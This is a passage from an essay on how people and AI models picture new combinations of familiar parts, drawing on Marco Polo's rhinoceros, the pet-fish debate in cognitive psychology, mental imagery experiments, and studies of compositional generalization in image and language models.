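Unlike Dürer, the Venetian traveller Marco Polo saw rhinoceroses himself, but the only description he had ready for them was that of a unicorn. On his way home from China in the 1290s, he stopped at Sumatra, which he called Java the Less. In *The Book of Ser Marco Polo*, he reports that the island has many unicorns, which are nearly as big as elephants and like to lie in mud. They have hair like a buffalo's, feet like an elephant's, a head like a wild boar's and a thick black horn. Polo found them ugly, "altogether different from what we fancied", and nothing like the unicorn in stories, which lets a virgin catch it.

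Kovesi writes that scholars and biologists agree that the animals Polo described were Sumatran rhinoceroses, which are hairy and fairly small. They have two horns, but the second is usually only a few centimetres long and easy to miss from a distance. Polo built his description out of other animals, as the writer in Lisbon did, and it is mostly accurate. However, he placed the horn in the middle of the forehead, like a unicorn's, rather than on the nose. Pliny had described a one-horned beast with an elephant's feet and a black horn in the same position, and Polo may have picked up the detail from stories, since he does not seem to have read much.

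In *Kant and the Platypus* (1999), the Italian novelist and philosopher Umberto Eco argues that when Marco Polo saw rhinoceroses, he could have announced a new kind of animal, but instead he kept the word "unicorn" and corrected its description. In Eco's terms, Polo changed the word's intension (the properties people associate with it) but not its extension (the things it applies to). Kripke later allowed that such a discovery could be described this way.

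Few of Polo's readers accepted the correction. An illustrated copy of his book from about 1410 has pale, horse-like unicorns. In the sixteenth century, Giovanni Battista Ramusio translated Polo into Italian and then helped design a wall map of Asia for the Doge's Palace in Venice. The map also had an ordinary white unicorn. These artists may have been following convention or not reading closely. But every part Polo listed was familiar, so anyone who wanted to draw his animal could have made a fair attempt. When restorers repainted the map in 1762, they replaced the unicorn with an Indian rhinoceros, probably Clara, whose body differed from that of the Sumatran rhinoceros Polo had described.

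### The platypus

George Shaw of the British Museum had a skin to examine when he published the first description of the platypus in 1799, but he suspected a hoax. EVS Translations' *Word of the day platypus* (2013) quotes his remark that it looked like "the beak of a duck engrafted on the head" of a quadruped. The skin was genuine, so anyone who pictured a quadruped with a duck's beak would have been largely right.

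Nobody could tell from a skin how the platypus reproduced. It had fur, and anatomists later found that the females made milk. In *On the Ova of the Ornithorhynchus paradoxus* (1834), the anatomist Richard Owen noted that naturalists generally assumed only animals that bear live young produce milk. The inference was reasonable, since it held for every other milk-producing animal they knew.

Robin writes in *Paradox on the Queensland Frontier* that Aboriginal informants and observers in Australia had correctly said that platypuses laid eggs, but European naturalists did not believe them. A Melbourne newspaper reported eggs from a captive platypus in 1864, as a letter in *Note on the Reproduction of the Monotremata* pointed out twenty years later.

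The British zoologist William Caldwell settled the matter in 1884. According to the University of Cambridge's *Discovered*, many Aboriginal Australians helped him gather about 1,400 specimens. These included an echidna carrying an egg in her pouch and a platypus that had laid one egg and was about to lay a second. On 29 August, Caldwell sent a telegram: "Monotremes oviparous, ovum meroblastic." It meant that the platypus and the echidna lay eggs, and that only part of the egg divides as the embryo grows, as in birds and reptiles.

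As Polo had done with "unicorn", zoologists then kept the word "mammal" and changed its description to allow for egg-laying. In the Times Higher Education interview *Parables and the pursuit of everyday meaning*, Eco spoke of "lines of resistance" in reality, meaning that some interpretations are not open to us. Zoologists had to accept that the platypus laid eggs, whether or not they called it a mammal.

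### Recognizing an animal from a report

Eco's main example of recognition is the Aztec ruler Montezuma, whose messengers told him that the Spanish invaders rode deer as high as the roofs of houses. Eco imagines the messengers imitating the animals' neighing and movements. He supposes that Montezuma formed a rough idea of horses, easily identified them when he met the Spaniards, and then adjusted the idea. Eco calls such an idea a "cognitive type", meaning whatever in a person's mind lets them recognize further examples. It can include sounds, smells, and the knowledge that people ride the animal. It can also be superficial, and Eco allows that the Aztecs might not have been able to tell a horse from a mule.

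Eco presents this as a thought experiment, so it is weak evidence that people can recognize an animal from a report. Montezuma would also have found the horses easy to identify, because Spaniards were riding them. In *Professor Whatever*, a hostile review of the book, the philosopher Simon Blackburn (2000) doubts that we usually recognize things by consulting an inner pattern. He repeats Wittgenstein's argument that if I needed a mental picture of red to pick out a red flower, I would need another picture to check that the first was red. This is a problem for some theories of recognition, but not for the claim that a description or a picture can help. A person looking at Dürer's print could compare it directly with an animal.

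The history of the African rhinoceros is better evidence. Europeans who knew only Dürer's image still recognized the African animal as a rhinoceros despite the print's errors, because no other animal is that large and has a horn on its nose. But those errors made the print misleading for naturalists who needed to tell one kind of rhinoceros from another.

Dürer's woodcut was a worse guide to what people could not see in it, such as how a rhinoceros moves and how its skin feels. Someone who believed the plates were real would expect the animal to move stiffly and feel like metal or tortoiseshell, but its skin bends at the folds and is soft enough between them for insects to bite.

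## Pet fish: when a whole has features its parts lack

Dürer gave the rhinoceros features that belonged to other animals. Someone who builds an idea out of familiar parts can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out features that none of the parts had. A typical pet does not live in a glass tank, and neither does a typical fish, but a typical pet fish does. Psychologists call a feature emergent when people ascribe it to a combined concept but to neither of its parts. If people could learn emergent features only by encountering the whole, anyone who had never encountered it would not know them, however well they knew the parts.

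### Prototypes and the guppy

Research on emergent features grew out of a dispute about prototypes, which are summaries of what typical members of a category are like. According to prototype theory, people decide whether something is a bird by how closely it resembles their prototype of a bird, which would explain why a robin seems a better example than a penguin. The theory also fits how people describe categories. Hampton (1996) notes in *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* that people describing birds mention flying and being light along with feathers and a beak, without separating what is true of most birds from what is true of all.

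The theory also has to explain how people combine two concepts. Most of its supporters borrowed a rule from fuzzy-set theory, a branch of mathematics in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Under this rule, a thing fits a combination only as well as it fits the part it fits worse:

fit to "pet fish" = min(fit to "pet", fit to "fish")

In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected to the rule. They thought that a guppy was obviously a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. The rule cannot produce this result, because it assigns the lower of the two scores, which cannot exceed either of them. If a guppy scores 0.70 as a pet and 0.80 as a fish, it scores only 0.70 as a pet fish.

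In *Conceptual Combination and Fuzzy Set Theory* (1982), Smith and Osherson acknowledged that this was only their own intuition and tested the rule on other people, using pictures of objects such as apples instead of guppies. One group of 20 people rated how well the pictured objects fitted an adjective, a second group rated how well they fitted a noun, and a third rated how well they fitted the two together, all on a 10-point scale. The table gives the average ratings for objects that had the property the adjective describes.

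| Type of combination | Example | Adjective alone | Noun alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The property is irrelevant to the noun | Unsliced apple | 8.71 | 7.25 | 8.65 |
| The property is typical of the noun | Red apple | 8.50 | 7.81 | 8.87 |
| The property is untypical of the noun | Brown apple | 6.93 | 3.54 | 8.52 |

The rule fails in every row, and its error is by far the largest in the last, where it predicts 3.54. Theorists had also proposed multiplying the two scores, but that does even worse, because the product of two fractions is lower than either one. Taking the higher score works fairly well for the first two rows but not for the third, where the combination scored well above both parts.

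A brown apple is a poor example of an apple but exactly what "brown apple" describes. Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988), in *Combining Prototypes*, therefore proposed that people compare the object with a modified prototype instead of combining two scores. They take their prototype of an apple, change its colour to brown, and give colour more weight than before. This accounts for the high ratings, but only the prototype's colour changes. Brown apples are usually also soft and unpleasant to eat, which a person will expect only if they know that apples turn brown as they rot.

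### Remembered features and inferred features

Hampton studied which features people carry over from the parts when they think about combinations such as "birds which are also pets". His default rule is that whatever is true of either part is true of the combination. But some features conflict. Pets are warm and fish are cold, so people have to drop one of the two. They generally keep a feature that they think every member of a category has, such as a fish's gills, but may drop one that they think only most members have.

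In a 1987 study, Hampton asked some people to list features of categories and their combinations, and others to rate how important each feature was. He counted a feature as emergent if people rated it unimportant for both parts but important for the combination in both orders, such as "birds which are pets" and "pets which are birds". Only 3 of 174 features passed this strict test: pet birds are small, pet birds live in cages, and sports which are also games have spectators. When Hampton also accepted features that were important in only one order, the number rose to 11, including the sharp blade of a tool that is also a weapon.

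Emergent features were therefore rare, and Hampton thinks people remembered most of them. The phrase "pet bird" brings parrots and parakeets to mind, and people report what they know about those. Someone who knew only about pets in general and birds in general could not predict that some pet birds talk. Using such memories breaks what the psychologist Lance Rips called the No Peeking Principle, because the person has looked at examples of the whole instead of working it out from its parts.

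The guppy example has the same weakness. We know that guppies are typical pet fish because we have seen aquariums. The example still counts against the rule of taking the lower score, but it isn't evidence that a person who had never seen or heard of a pet fish would think of anything like a guppy.

Memory is hard to keep out of these experiments. In a later study, Hampton used the logical rule that if no dwellings have a feature, then no dwellings that are not buildings can have it. People clearly broke this rule for only 6 of the 51 features tested. For instance, they thought that no dwellings were for relaxing away from home, but that 10% of dwellings that are not buildings were. The second phrase presumably reminded them of tents, which they had not counted as dwellings before.

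People can also work out an emergent feature. Someone who had never heard of pet birds might still conclude that they live in cages or have clipped wings, because a bird could otherwise fly away and feed itself. Hampton's other examples are pet skunks, which must not be able to stink up the house, and pet snakes, which must not be venomous. To infer this, people have to imagine the animal in a home, notice the problem and think of a solution. They may infer the right feature but the wrong cause. Hampton suggests that people might imagine that both skunks and snakes have had surgery. Some American owners do have a skunk's scent glands removed, but most people who want a pet snake buy a harmless species.

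Someone who has never met the whole can only infer its features. Surprising combinations of social categories are better for studying this inference, since few people know, for example, a carpenter who went to Harvard. *Combining Social Concepts* (Kunda, Miller and Claire, 1990) reported four studies of such combinations. People often explained why a Harvard graduate would become a carpenter, citing reasons such as disillusionment with business or an ambition to make very fine furniture. Their descriptions also included features they did not use to describe either part alone. People reasoned about causes most often for the combinations they found most surprising, which suggests that surprise may prompt them to look for an explanation.

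Hampton also describes an experiment from the same year by Hastie, Schroeder and Weber, who asked people to rate imagined individuals on 15 scales, such as warm to cold. They counted a feature as emergent if the rating for the combination was at least one step outside the range of its parts' ratings. This happened in 33% of ratings for clashing combinations, such as a Republican social worker, and in 23% for matching ones, such as a Republican bank teller. Some of these cases are probably noise, because a person rating the same thing twice could easily move by one step. The difference between the two figures is therefore more informative than either figure alone. When people thought aloud, some said they were remembering somebody similar, while others applied general rules about life or imagined how the imagined person would cope.

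Quinn, Hutter and colleagues (2009) point out in *Causal reasoning and social-category combination* that much of the evidence for causal reasoning comes from people's reports of their own thinking. Clashing ideas also do not always produce new features. Sarah Hampson found none when people imagined how somebody with two conflicting traits, such as thorough and haphazard, would behave. Hampton suggests that people readily suppose a trait to explain odd behaviour, but rarely invent odd behaviour to make sense of conflicting traits.

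Causal reasoning also doesn't have to be accurate. In another of Hampton's studies, people judged an Oxford graduate who works in a factory, taking the point of view of either a graduate or a factory worker. Those taking the graduate's view thought he was lazy or might have had a breakdown, and those taking the worker's view thought he was a failure. These explanations are plausible, but the study gave people no way to check them against real graduates in factories. Across all the pairs in the study, people considered 63 features false of both parts but ascribed 22 of them to the combination.

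Hampton excluded memory most directly by asking 20 people to imagine objects that nobody had ever encountered, such as a piece of furniture that is also a kind of fruit. He used nine such pairs of categories. By his rough count, the responses contained about 220 features that belonged mainly to one of the parts and 170 that were emergent, a far higher proportion of emergent features than in the 1987 study. A bird that was also a kitchen utensil had a serrated beak, could not fly and ate kitchen rubbish. A cooking stove that was also a bicycle had steam valves on its handlebars. People found it hardest to imagine a food flavouring that is also a tool.

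Many of these features resolved a conflict between the parts. Fruit rots but furniture lasts, so some people imagined a fruit that took a very long time to decay, and others imagined furniture that its owner had to replace regularly. Others left the fruit growing on its plant, in a large pot in the living room. One person expected a lampshade that was also a book to catch fire, while another imagined it was fireproof. Neither was mistaken, because the object was imaginary. The experiment is good evidence that people can invent emergent features for a whole they have never encountered, but it cannot measure how often such features would be correct for a real one.

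### Whether concepts are prototypes

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew a more general conclusion from pet fish. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), they defended what they called the Standard Objection to prototype theory. They argued that concepts must be compositional because people can keep forming new concepts from the ones they have. Prototypes are not compositional, they said, so concepts cannot be prototypes.

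The example supports this objection because anyone who has the concepts of a pet and of a fish can understand "pet fish" the first time they hear it. They know it applies to any fish that is somebody's pet, even if they don't know that most pet fish are small and live in tanks. If the concept of a pet fish were its prototype, they would not have the concept until they learned this. Fodor also argued in 1981 that some combined concepts have no prototype at all. There is no typical example of a fish whose owner was born on a Tuesday, but the phrase is easy to understand.

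Defenders of prototypes can reply that people combine them by default and then correct the result with whatever else they know. A listener who hears that a neighbour has a pet fish may first assume that it has fins and gills, like other fish, and lives in the neighbour's home, like other pets. They then realise that a fish would die on the carpet, so they imagine it in a tank of water. On this account, the tank need not be part of either prototype.

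This is a plausible description of how people think, but it does not fully answer the objection. The correction can draw on anything the listener knows about water, glass or houses, so two listeners who know different things will form different prototypes of a pet fish, although both understand the phrase and mean the same by it. Smith, Osherson and colleagues accept that there is more to a concept than its prototype, and offer their model only for combinations that have a prototype.

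Some of Hampton's results are a problem for both sides. Many people who said that chess is not a sport later agreed that it is a "sport which is a game". If they understood the phrase strictly through its parts, they contradicted themselves. Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, treats such results as important evidence that membership of a combined category depends on more than the parts and how they combine. But participants may have used "sport" more loosely when it came next to "game". If so, the meaning of a part changed, and the parts could still determine the meaning of the whole.

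A better formula for how typical a guppy is as a pet fish would probably not end the dispute. Shani compared ten mathematical frameworks for representing concepts and found none that naturally supports both judgements of similarity, which prototypes explain well, and the composition of concepts.

Fodor and Lepore's argument mainly concerns knowing what the words mean. Predicting where a pet fish lives or what it looks like takes inferential understanding, and for that a person needs to know about typical pets, typical fish, and what a fish needs to stay alive.

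### Discovering something in a mental image

A person can work out that a pet fish needs a tank without a mental picture. Other features of a whole are easy to miss until one sees the parts in place. If we lay a capital D on its flat side and put a capital J underneath, they look like an umbrella, which few people would guess from knowing the alphabet. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) tested whether people can make such discoveries with their eyes closed in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*.

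In the first of the three experiments, 12 students imagined pairs of simple figures joined together, such as an H with an X on top of it. They reported 120 geometric shapes that neither figure contained, such as triangles, and 39 new letters, numbers or familiar objects, including a tilted hourglass in the H and X. All 12 found at least one new shape, and 9 found at least one new letter, number or object. When they opened their eyes and drew what they had imagined, they found another 31 letters, numbers and objects, so they had missed nearly half of those they could recognize on paper.

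In the second experiment, the same students had to recognize the whole image. One set of instructions was to imagine a B, turn it a quarter turn to the left, put a triangle of the same width below it, pointing down, and remove the horizontal line. The result is a heart. The students' drawings indicated that they followed the instructions correctly in 43 of 72 trials, and they named the intended object in 25 of those. In the other 18, they didn't name it from the image alone, but in 15 of these they recognized it once they saw their own drawing. They never named the object in the 14 trials where they went badly wrong, so they were probably not guessing from the instructions.

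The third experiment was a further check against guessing. Another 12 students worked with new figures and had to guess the final object after each step. No one guessed correctly after the first step, and only 3 of 72 trials produced a correct guess after the second. When students formed the final image correctly, they named the object about 48% of the time.

Earlier experiments by Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg (1985) had suggested that nobody could do this. They showed people an ambiguous figure, such as the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, then removed it and asked them to find the other animal in their mental image. Nobody succeeded in any of the four experiments, although they had practised on other reversible figures and some had very vivid imagery. When they drew the figure from memory, they could see the other animal in the drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded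 that a mental image is tied to the interpretation it had when the person formed it.

Finke and colleagues reply that to turn the duck into a rabbit, a person has to reverse the direction the head faces and turn the bill into ears at the same time. This may be too much for a mental image, because its parts fade and the person has to keep renewing them. The instructions for the umbrella, by contrast, had already put every part in the right position, so people only had to recognize the result.

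Slezak (1991), in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected*, objects that the letters and shapes meant very little to people, so they had no real interpretation to overcome. He used silhouettes that look like one animal upright and another on their side, such as a duckling that becomes a rabbit. People saw the second animal at once when he turned the figure on a screen. When they had to imagine turning it, they succeeded with 35% of the figures, but nobody succeeded with the first one, the only one for which they had no reason to expect a second animal. Many described the rotated duckling as a duckling on its back. Slezak admits that practice might explain some of the later successes, and that he showed the figures in a fixed order, with the most suitable ones first.

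In *Mental images can be ambiguous*, Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues later identified conditions under which people can reverse the duck and rabbit in their imagination. Having already interpreted an image therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to discover something new in it. Someone who assembles an unfamiliar animal from a description may have an advantage, because they start with the parts and have no earlier picture of the whole to overcome. It would still be worth drawing the animal, because in both sets of experiments people saw things in their drawings that they had missed in their mental images.

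People also tend to stay close to familiar wholes when they are free to invent anything. Hampton reports that when the psychologist Thomas Ward (1994) asked people to invent animals from another planet, they tended to use particular animals from Earth as templates. Hampton's own participants did much the same with the furniture that was also a fruit, imagining an orange as an easy chair, a banana as a bench and a pumpkin as a pouffe. A person who starts from a dog gets eyes, legs and a mouth in a workable arrangement without having to decide on each of them, but is unlikely to end up with an animal as different from a dog as a jellyfish is.

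## A peacock eating rice: when known parts are enough for a new event

Someone who has watched chickens eat rice, and has seen peacocks but never one feeding, can easily picture a peacock eating rice. They can imagine it lowering its head, picking up a few grains with the tip of its beak and lifting its head again, with its long tail trailing behind it. The event is new to them, but they already know what a peacock looks like and how a similar bird eats rice.

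Machine learning researchers call this compositional generalization, the ability to handle a new combination correctly after learning only other combinations of its parts. DeepMind's *Imagine this* describes an early network that learned visual features such as colour and shape, and then learned words for concepts from as few as five labelled images each. It could produce images of blue apples from the instruction "blue AND apple" without having seen one. This case is easy because changing an apple's colour doesn't change its shape. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features from new arrangements of objects and relations. A peacock eating rice is a new arrangement of objects, and a person has to know what a beak does to rice to picture it correctly.

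### Reusable interactions

In *Learning by Analogy*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the peacock as their main example and tried to state exactly when such a combination is possible. They studied models that generate images from captions and made two assumptions about the world those images show.

The first assumption is that interactions are reusable modules. A beak picks up rice the same way on any bird, so a learner who has seen chickens eat rice can apply that knowledge to other birds. The second assumption is that similar things differ in few features. Peacocks and chickens both have beaks and wings and differ mainly in features such as the tail and comb, so most of what a learner knows about chickens also applies to peacocks.

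Kong and colleagues arrange features in a hierarchy. The caption, at the top, specifies whole things such as a peacock or rice. These give rise to features such as a beak and a tail, which give rise to more detailed ones, and the lowest level produces the pixels. The features are hidden, because the learner has only captions and images. Below the top levels, each feature follows a rule of its own:

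z = g(Pa(z), ε)

Here z is the feature, and Pa(z) is its parents, the features one level up that directly affect it. The term ε is random variation unrelated to the parents, and g is the rule that determines z from Pa(z) and ε. If z is the way a bird pecks at rice, its parents are the beak and the grains.

If the training images show peacocks without rice and rice without peacocks, two models could agree on all of those images and still produce completely different images for "peacock eating rice", because the training data are not enough to distinguish the models. Theorem 3.1 gives a condition under which the data are sufficient.

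### Theorem 3.1

A new combination d is composable if, for every hidden feature z, there is some training combination d′ such that

supp(Pa(z) | d) ⊆ supp(Pa(z) | d′)

"Supp" is short for support, the range of values something can take. The left side is the range of values the parents of z can have in the new scene, and the right side is their range in a training scene. "⊆" means the first range lies entirely within the second. "Composable" means that any model whose rules are correct for the training scenes is also correct for d.

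In other words, each rule must receive only inputs that it has already received in some training scene. That scene can be different for each feature, but all the parents of one feature must appear together in the same scene. For the peacock, it works out like this:

| Hidden feature | Its parents | Training scene with the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | The peacock | A peacock in a garden |
| Tail | The peacock | A peacock in a garden |
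| Grains | The rice | A chicken eating rice |
| Pecking | The beak and the grains | A chicken eating rice |

The proof compares two models that have the same rules for all the training scenes. They agree on how a beak picks up rice for every beak and grain in the chicken scene. If the peacock's beak and its rice are within that range, the models also agree on how the peacock pecks. The same holds for every other feature, so they agree on the whole scene.

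The last row of the table depends on peacocks having beaks like those of chickens, so it uses the assumption about similar things. Read strictly, this condition fails if a peacock's beak is even slightly longer than any chicken's. Nobody would expect a few millimetres to matter, but to justify this we would also have to assume that a small change in the beak makes only a small change in the pecking.

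The condition clearly fails for a learner who has seen chickens, peacocks and rice but has never seen any bird eat. Like Hume's reader with the marble slabs, this learner knows the parts but not how they interact.

Imagining a flamingo eating rice is a more instructive failure. Flamingos do eat rice, in flooded fields in the south of France. Someone who has seen chickens eat, but has only seen flamingos standing, would probably imagine a flamingo pecking. But a flamingo feeds with its head upside down in the water, using its tongue to pump water through its bent beak, which strains out the food. Chickens don't have bent beaks, so no training scene shows how a bent beak changes the way a bird eats. The learner has no sign that this information is missing, and may imagine the wrong picture as easily as the right one for the peacock.

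The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a learner who doesn't meet it has no guarantee of success but may still succeed. Just before stating the theorem, though, Kong and colleagues write that generalization is possible "if and only if" the learner already has the module from another example. They do not prove the "only if" part, and it is false for the condition in the theorem. Suppose chickens have beaks like those of smaller peacocks, and turkeys like those of larger ones. Neither bird covers the whole range of peacock beaks, so the condition fails, but a learner who has seen both eat rice has seen every case that matters. People can also work out some interactions they have never seen, as when they infer an emergent feature such as a pet bird's cage.

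### Why it helps if few things interact

The condition is easier to meet when each feature has few parents, which Kong and colleagues call sparsity. If each parent can take ten values, two parents have 100 possible combinations and five have 100,000. If the way a bird pecks also depended on its tail, watching chickens would not help, because no chicken has a peacock's tail.

Bradley (2025) found experimental support for this in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*. Bradley trained image models on scenes of one to three simple objects, then asked them for more objects at given locations. A model trained with the locations of all the objects on a grid could produce up to seven objects at least some of the time. A model trained with the location of only one object per scene managed two, and a model trained with the locations as a list managed three.

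In the successful model, each part of the image depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby locations. The other two models also relied on distant locations. When Bradley rebuilt them so that each part could depend only on what was relevant to it, both succeeded with nine objects. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the dependencies changed the ability. But the objects in these scenes are only near each other, and none acts on another as a beak does when it picks up rice.

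### Finding the right features

The theorem assumes that the learner already has the right features and rules. A model could fit every training image with a feature that combines the beak and the tail, but it would then have no separate rule about beaks to carry over from chickens. Features are identifiable if the data rule out such mixtures, so that each feature in the model corresponds to one real feature and either can be calculated from the other. The model might measure beaks on a different scale, but its measurement must not include anything about tails.

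Kong and colleagues prove that the features are identifiable under four conditions. The image must preserve all the information about the features. The probabilities must change smoothly. Features on the same level must not affect each other directly, so a dog's eyes and nose, for instance, can be related only through something higher up, such as its breed. The level above must vary enough, and in ways that affect different features differently. For ten features, this takes at least 21 suitable settings of that level.

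These are strong assumptions. A photograph of a peacock taken from behind does not preserve all the information, because it does not show the beak. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the condition about features on the same level may be too restrictive, and that the hidden structure of real images is hard to check directly.

Earlier theories of composition assumed simpler interactions. In an additive model, the image is the sum of a separate contribution from each object:

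x = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂)

An additive model can put a peacock beside some rice, but it cannot represent what either does to the other. Other theories assumed that each object affects its own region of the image, or allowed only interactions that fit a simple polynomial. Kong and colleagues allow the rules to take any form, but their theory requires more experience. Seeing the peacock and the rice separately can be enough for an additive model, because it assumes there is no interaction to learn.

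### The experiments with images

Kong and colleagues applied these ideas to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image that fits a caption. In their version, HierDiff, a language model splits the caption into three descriptions of separate objects. HierDiff follows the full caption in the early steps and relies increasingly on the three descriptions later, when it fills in the details. To keep interactions sparse, training penalizes HierDiff for using the same region of the image for more than one description.

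They tested HierDiff on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 detailed captions, each of which involves several objects. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Overall | Relations between objects |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63.18 | 73.49 |
| ELLA, an earlier method | 74.91 | 84.03 |
| HierDiff | 79.28 | 86.82 |
| HierDiff without the penalty | Not given | 87.14 |
| HierDiff without the penalty or the gradual shift | Not given | 86.29 |

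The last two rows show that the theory explains little of the large overall improvement. Without either of the two new ideas, HierDiff still scores about 13 points higher on relations than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of that gain probably comes from its better text encoder and its training images. The penalty raises the score for global properties of the image from 83.09 to 85.77 but does not improve the score for relations. A much larger version of HierDiff scored 84.9 overall, compared with 84.7 for the model it was based on.

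The method also does not fit the peacock example very well. The peacock has to touch the rice to eat it, but the penalty discourages overlap, and the language model is instructed to avoid interactions between the descriptions. It turned a caption about a peacock eating ice cream into one description of a peacock eating and another of ice cream visibly disappearing. Kong and colleagues note that too much sparsity can cause problems when many things interact, and in one such image the model left out some herbs.

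None of this tests Theorem 3.1 directly, because nobody checked whether the captions described new combinations. Bradley points out that the training data of large image models are not public, so a model that draws a cat eating sushi with chopsticks may have been trained on such an image. A direct test would remove every image of a peacock with rice from the training data, then compare a model trained on images of chickens eating rice to one trained without them.

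*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) extracts reusable prototypes from a trained image model and uses them to produce combinations that were held out of the training data. The results suggest that the model had already learned much of what it needed for those combinations, but the tests covered only new combinations of known parts.

No people took part in these experiments either. Kong and colleagues cite psychologists for the idea that people understand new combinations by analogy, but they do not test whether people break a peacock down into features. A person might instead remember a particular chicken eating and imagine a peacock in its place, much as Ward's participants based their alien animals on animals from Earth. Both methods lead to the same picture of the peacock, so the flamingo would be a better test. A person who thinks about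 the flamingo's beak separately may notice that its shape could matter.

### A mouse chasing a cat

A new event can have familiar parts and a familiar interaction, with only the roles reversed, as when a person is on a cat rather than a cat on a person. A list of concepts does not distinguish the two. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) leave this problem aside in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* and study what a model needs in order to recognize familiar things in any combination. They prove that, under certain assumptions about its training, such a model must represent an image as a sum of contributions from each concept, with the contributions of different concepts at right angles to each other. The models they examined meet this requirement only partly, and those that come closer do better on new combinations.

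Image models have had trouble with this distinction. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), DALL-E 3 drew a dog chasing a cat correctly in 21 of 30 attempts, but did far worse with a cat chasing a dog. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on ten actions, such as chasing, riding and feeding. When they asked for a mouse chasing a cat, the models usually drew a cat chasing a mouse. Yet the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which must also be rare in the training data. Malakouti and Kovashka concluded that the models failed both because the training data contained few mice chasing cats and because it contained so many cats chasing mice.

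Theorem 3.1 does not cover this kind of failure because it depends only on whether the inputs to a rule occurred in training, not on how often. A real model with limited training can have all the examples it needs and still fall back on the most common scene.

Malakouti and Kovashka then trained one of the models, SDXL, further on images of scenes such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. Each of these teaches one of the two roles, similar to how the theorem uses different training scenes for different features. An automatic measure scored, out of 100, how well the images for the unusual captions matched the intended scene and its reverse. The extra training raised the score for the intended scene from 56.6 to 57.9 and lowered the score for the reverse from 79.7 to 65.8. The images had become much less like the wrong scene but hardly more like the right one. People nevertheless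 preferred the new images in 69% of comparisons and the original SDXL's images in 22%.

### Composition and analogy in transformers

Kong and colleagues call their account a theory of analogy, but *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats composition and analogy as different abilities. Composition chains known facts. For example, if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. Analogy, in Gentner's sense, would match the sun in the solar system with the proton in an atom.

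To compare composition and analogy, Minegishi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an invented world of 20 items in two equal groups. Within each group, a labelled relation connected every item to every other. The pattern of relations was the same in both groups, so each item had a counterpart in the other group. The models learned the individual relations, most of the two-step chains and most of the pairs of counterparts. They were then tested on the remaining chains, which required composition, and the remaining pairs, which required analogy.

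The models first memorized the training facts, then learned to compose them, and only later learned to find counterparts. Analogy was also much more fragile. It failed when there were only 100 relations, probably because the model could not distinguish the items by their roles. It also failed when the training data left out 90% of the pairs. Larger models were consistently better at composition, but models of medium width did best at analogy. In one setting, a model learned to find counterparts and then gradually lost the ability with further training.

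A transformer represents each item as a list of numbers, or vector. As the models learned the analogy, the vectors for the two groups came to form similar patterns. The model could then get from any item to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector f:

counterpart ≈ item + f

Minegishi and colleagues found similar patterns inside Gemma 2 and Llama, two families of ordinary language models, although most of this evidence is correlational. Gemma 2's performance depended on the puzzle's format. The smaller version gave the correct answer a probability of 74% in one format, but 9% when the items were written as bare numbers.

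Removing many of the individual relations from the training data prevented analogy but did little harm to composition. This is compatible with Kong and colleagues' finding that sparsity helps, because the two groups use the term differently. Kong and colleagues call a world sparse when few things affect each feature, while Minegishi and colleagues call a graph sparse when the learner knows few relations between the items. Both abilities do best when the learner knows a great deal about a world in which few things interact.

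By this standard, the peacock example is mainly composition. Peacocks and chickens both have beaks, so the learner doesn't have to discover that two quite different things play the same role.

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, use a broader definition of analogy that fits the peacock example better. By their definition, if two things share some properties and one has a further property, we infer that the other has it too. They count a transfer as successful whether or not the conclusion is true. In one example, they treat a pika, a small relative of the rabbit, as a bird with feathers.

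Xu and colleagues found that the order of learning matters. In one experiment, they taught language models that people use both chairs and sofas for resting, and that a sofa is furniture. They then tested whether the models would classify a chair as furniture. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 84% of such cases when it learned all the facts together, and in 75% when it learned the similarity first. When it learned the similarity last, it succeeded in only 34%, because it had not come to represent the two things similarly.

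The models had to answer from memory. In a related way, people often fail to think of a useful comparison even when they remember a similar case. But a peacock looks so much like a chicken that few people would miss the resemblance, even if they had learned how chickens eat long before they saw a peacock.

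## Electricity as flowing water: learning an unseen system by analogy

Nobody can see an electric current, and a wire that carries one looks the same as a wire that doesn't. To understand what happens inside the wire, a learner has to compare it to a system they can observe, usually water in pipes. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) quotes the instructions for a lamp kit, which describe wire as the pipe that electricity "flows" through and volts as electrical pressure.

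### What carries over from water to electricity

A current is not wet, cold or transparent, so the learner has to ignore much of what they know about water. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed rules for what people keep and what they drop. They amount to five steps:

1. The learner matches objects by the parts they play. A pipe corresponds to a wire, a pump or a raised tank to a battery, and a narrow stretch of pipe to a resistor, a component that impedes the current.
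2. They leave attributes behind. An attribute belongs to a single object, like the wetness of water. Batteries and reservoirs both tend to be cylindrical, but this does nothing to support the analogy.
3. They carry over relations, which hold between two or more objects. If a relation R holds between b₁ and b₂ in the base, they suppose that it also holds between the corresponding objects in the target: R(b₁, b₂) → R(t₁, t₂).
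4. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but people who compare an atom to the solar system carry over only the difference in mass, because it helps to explain which body revolves around the other.
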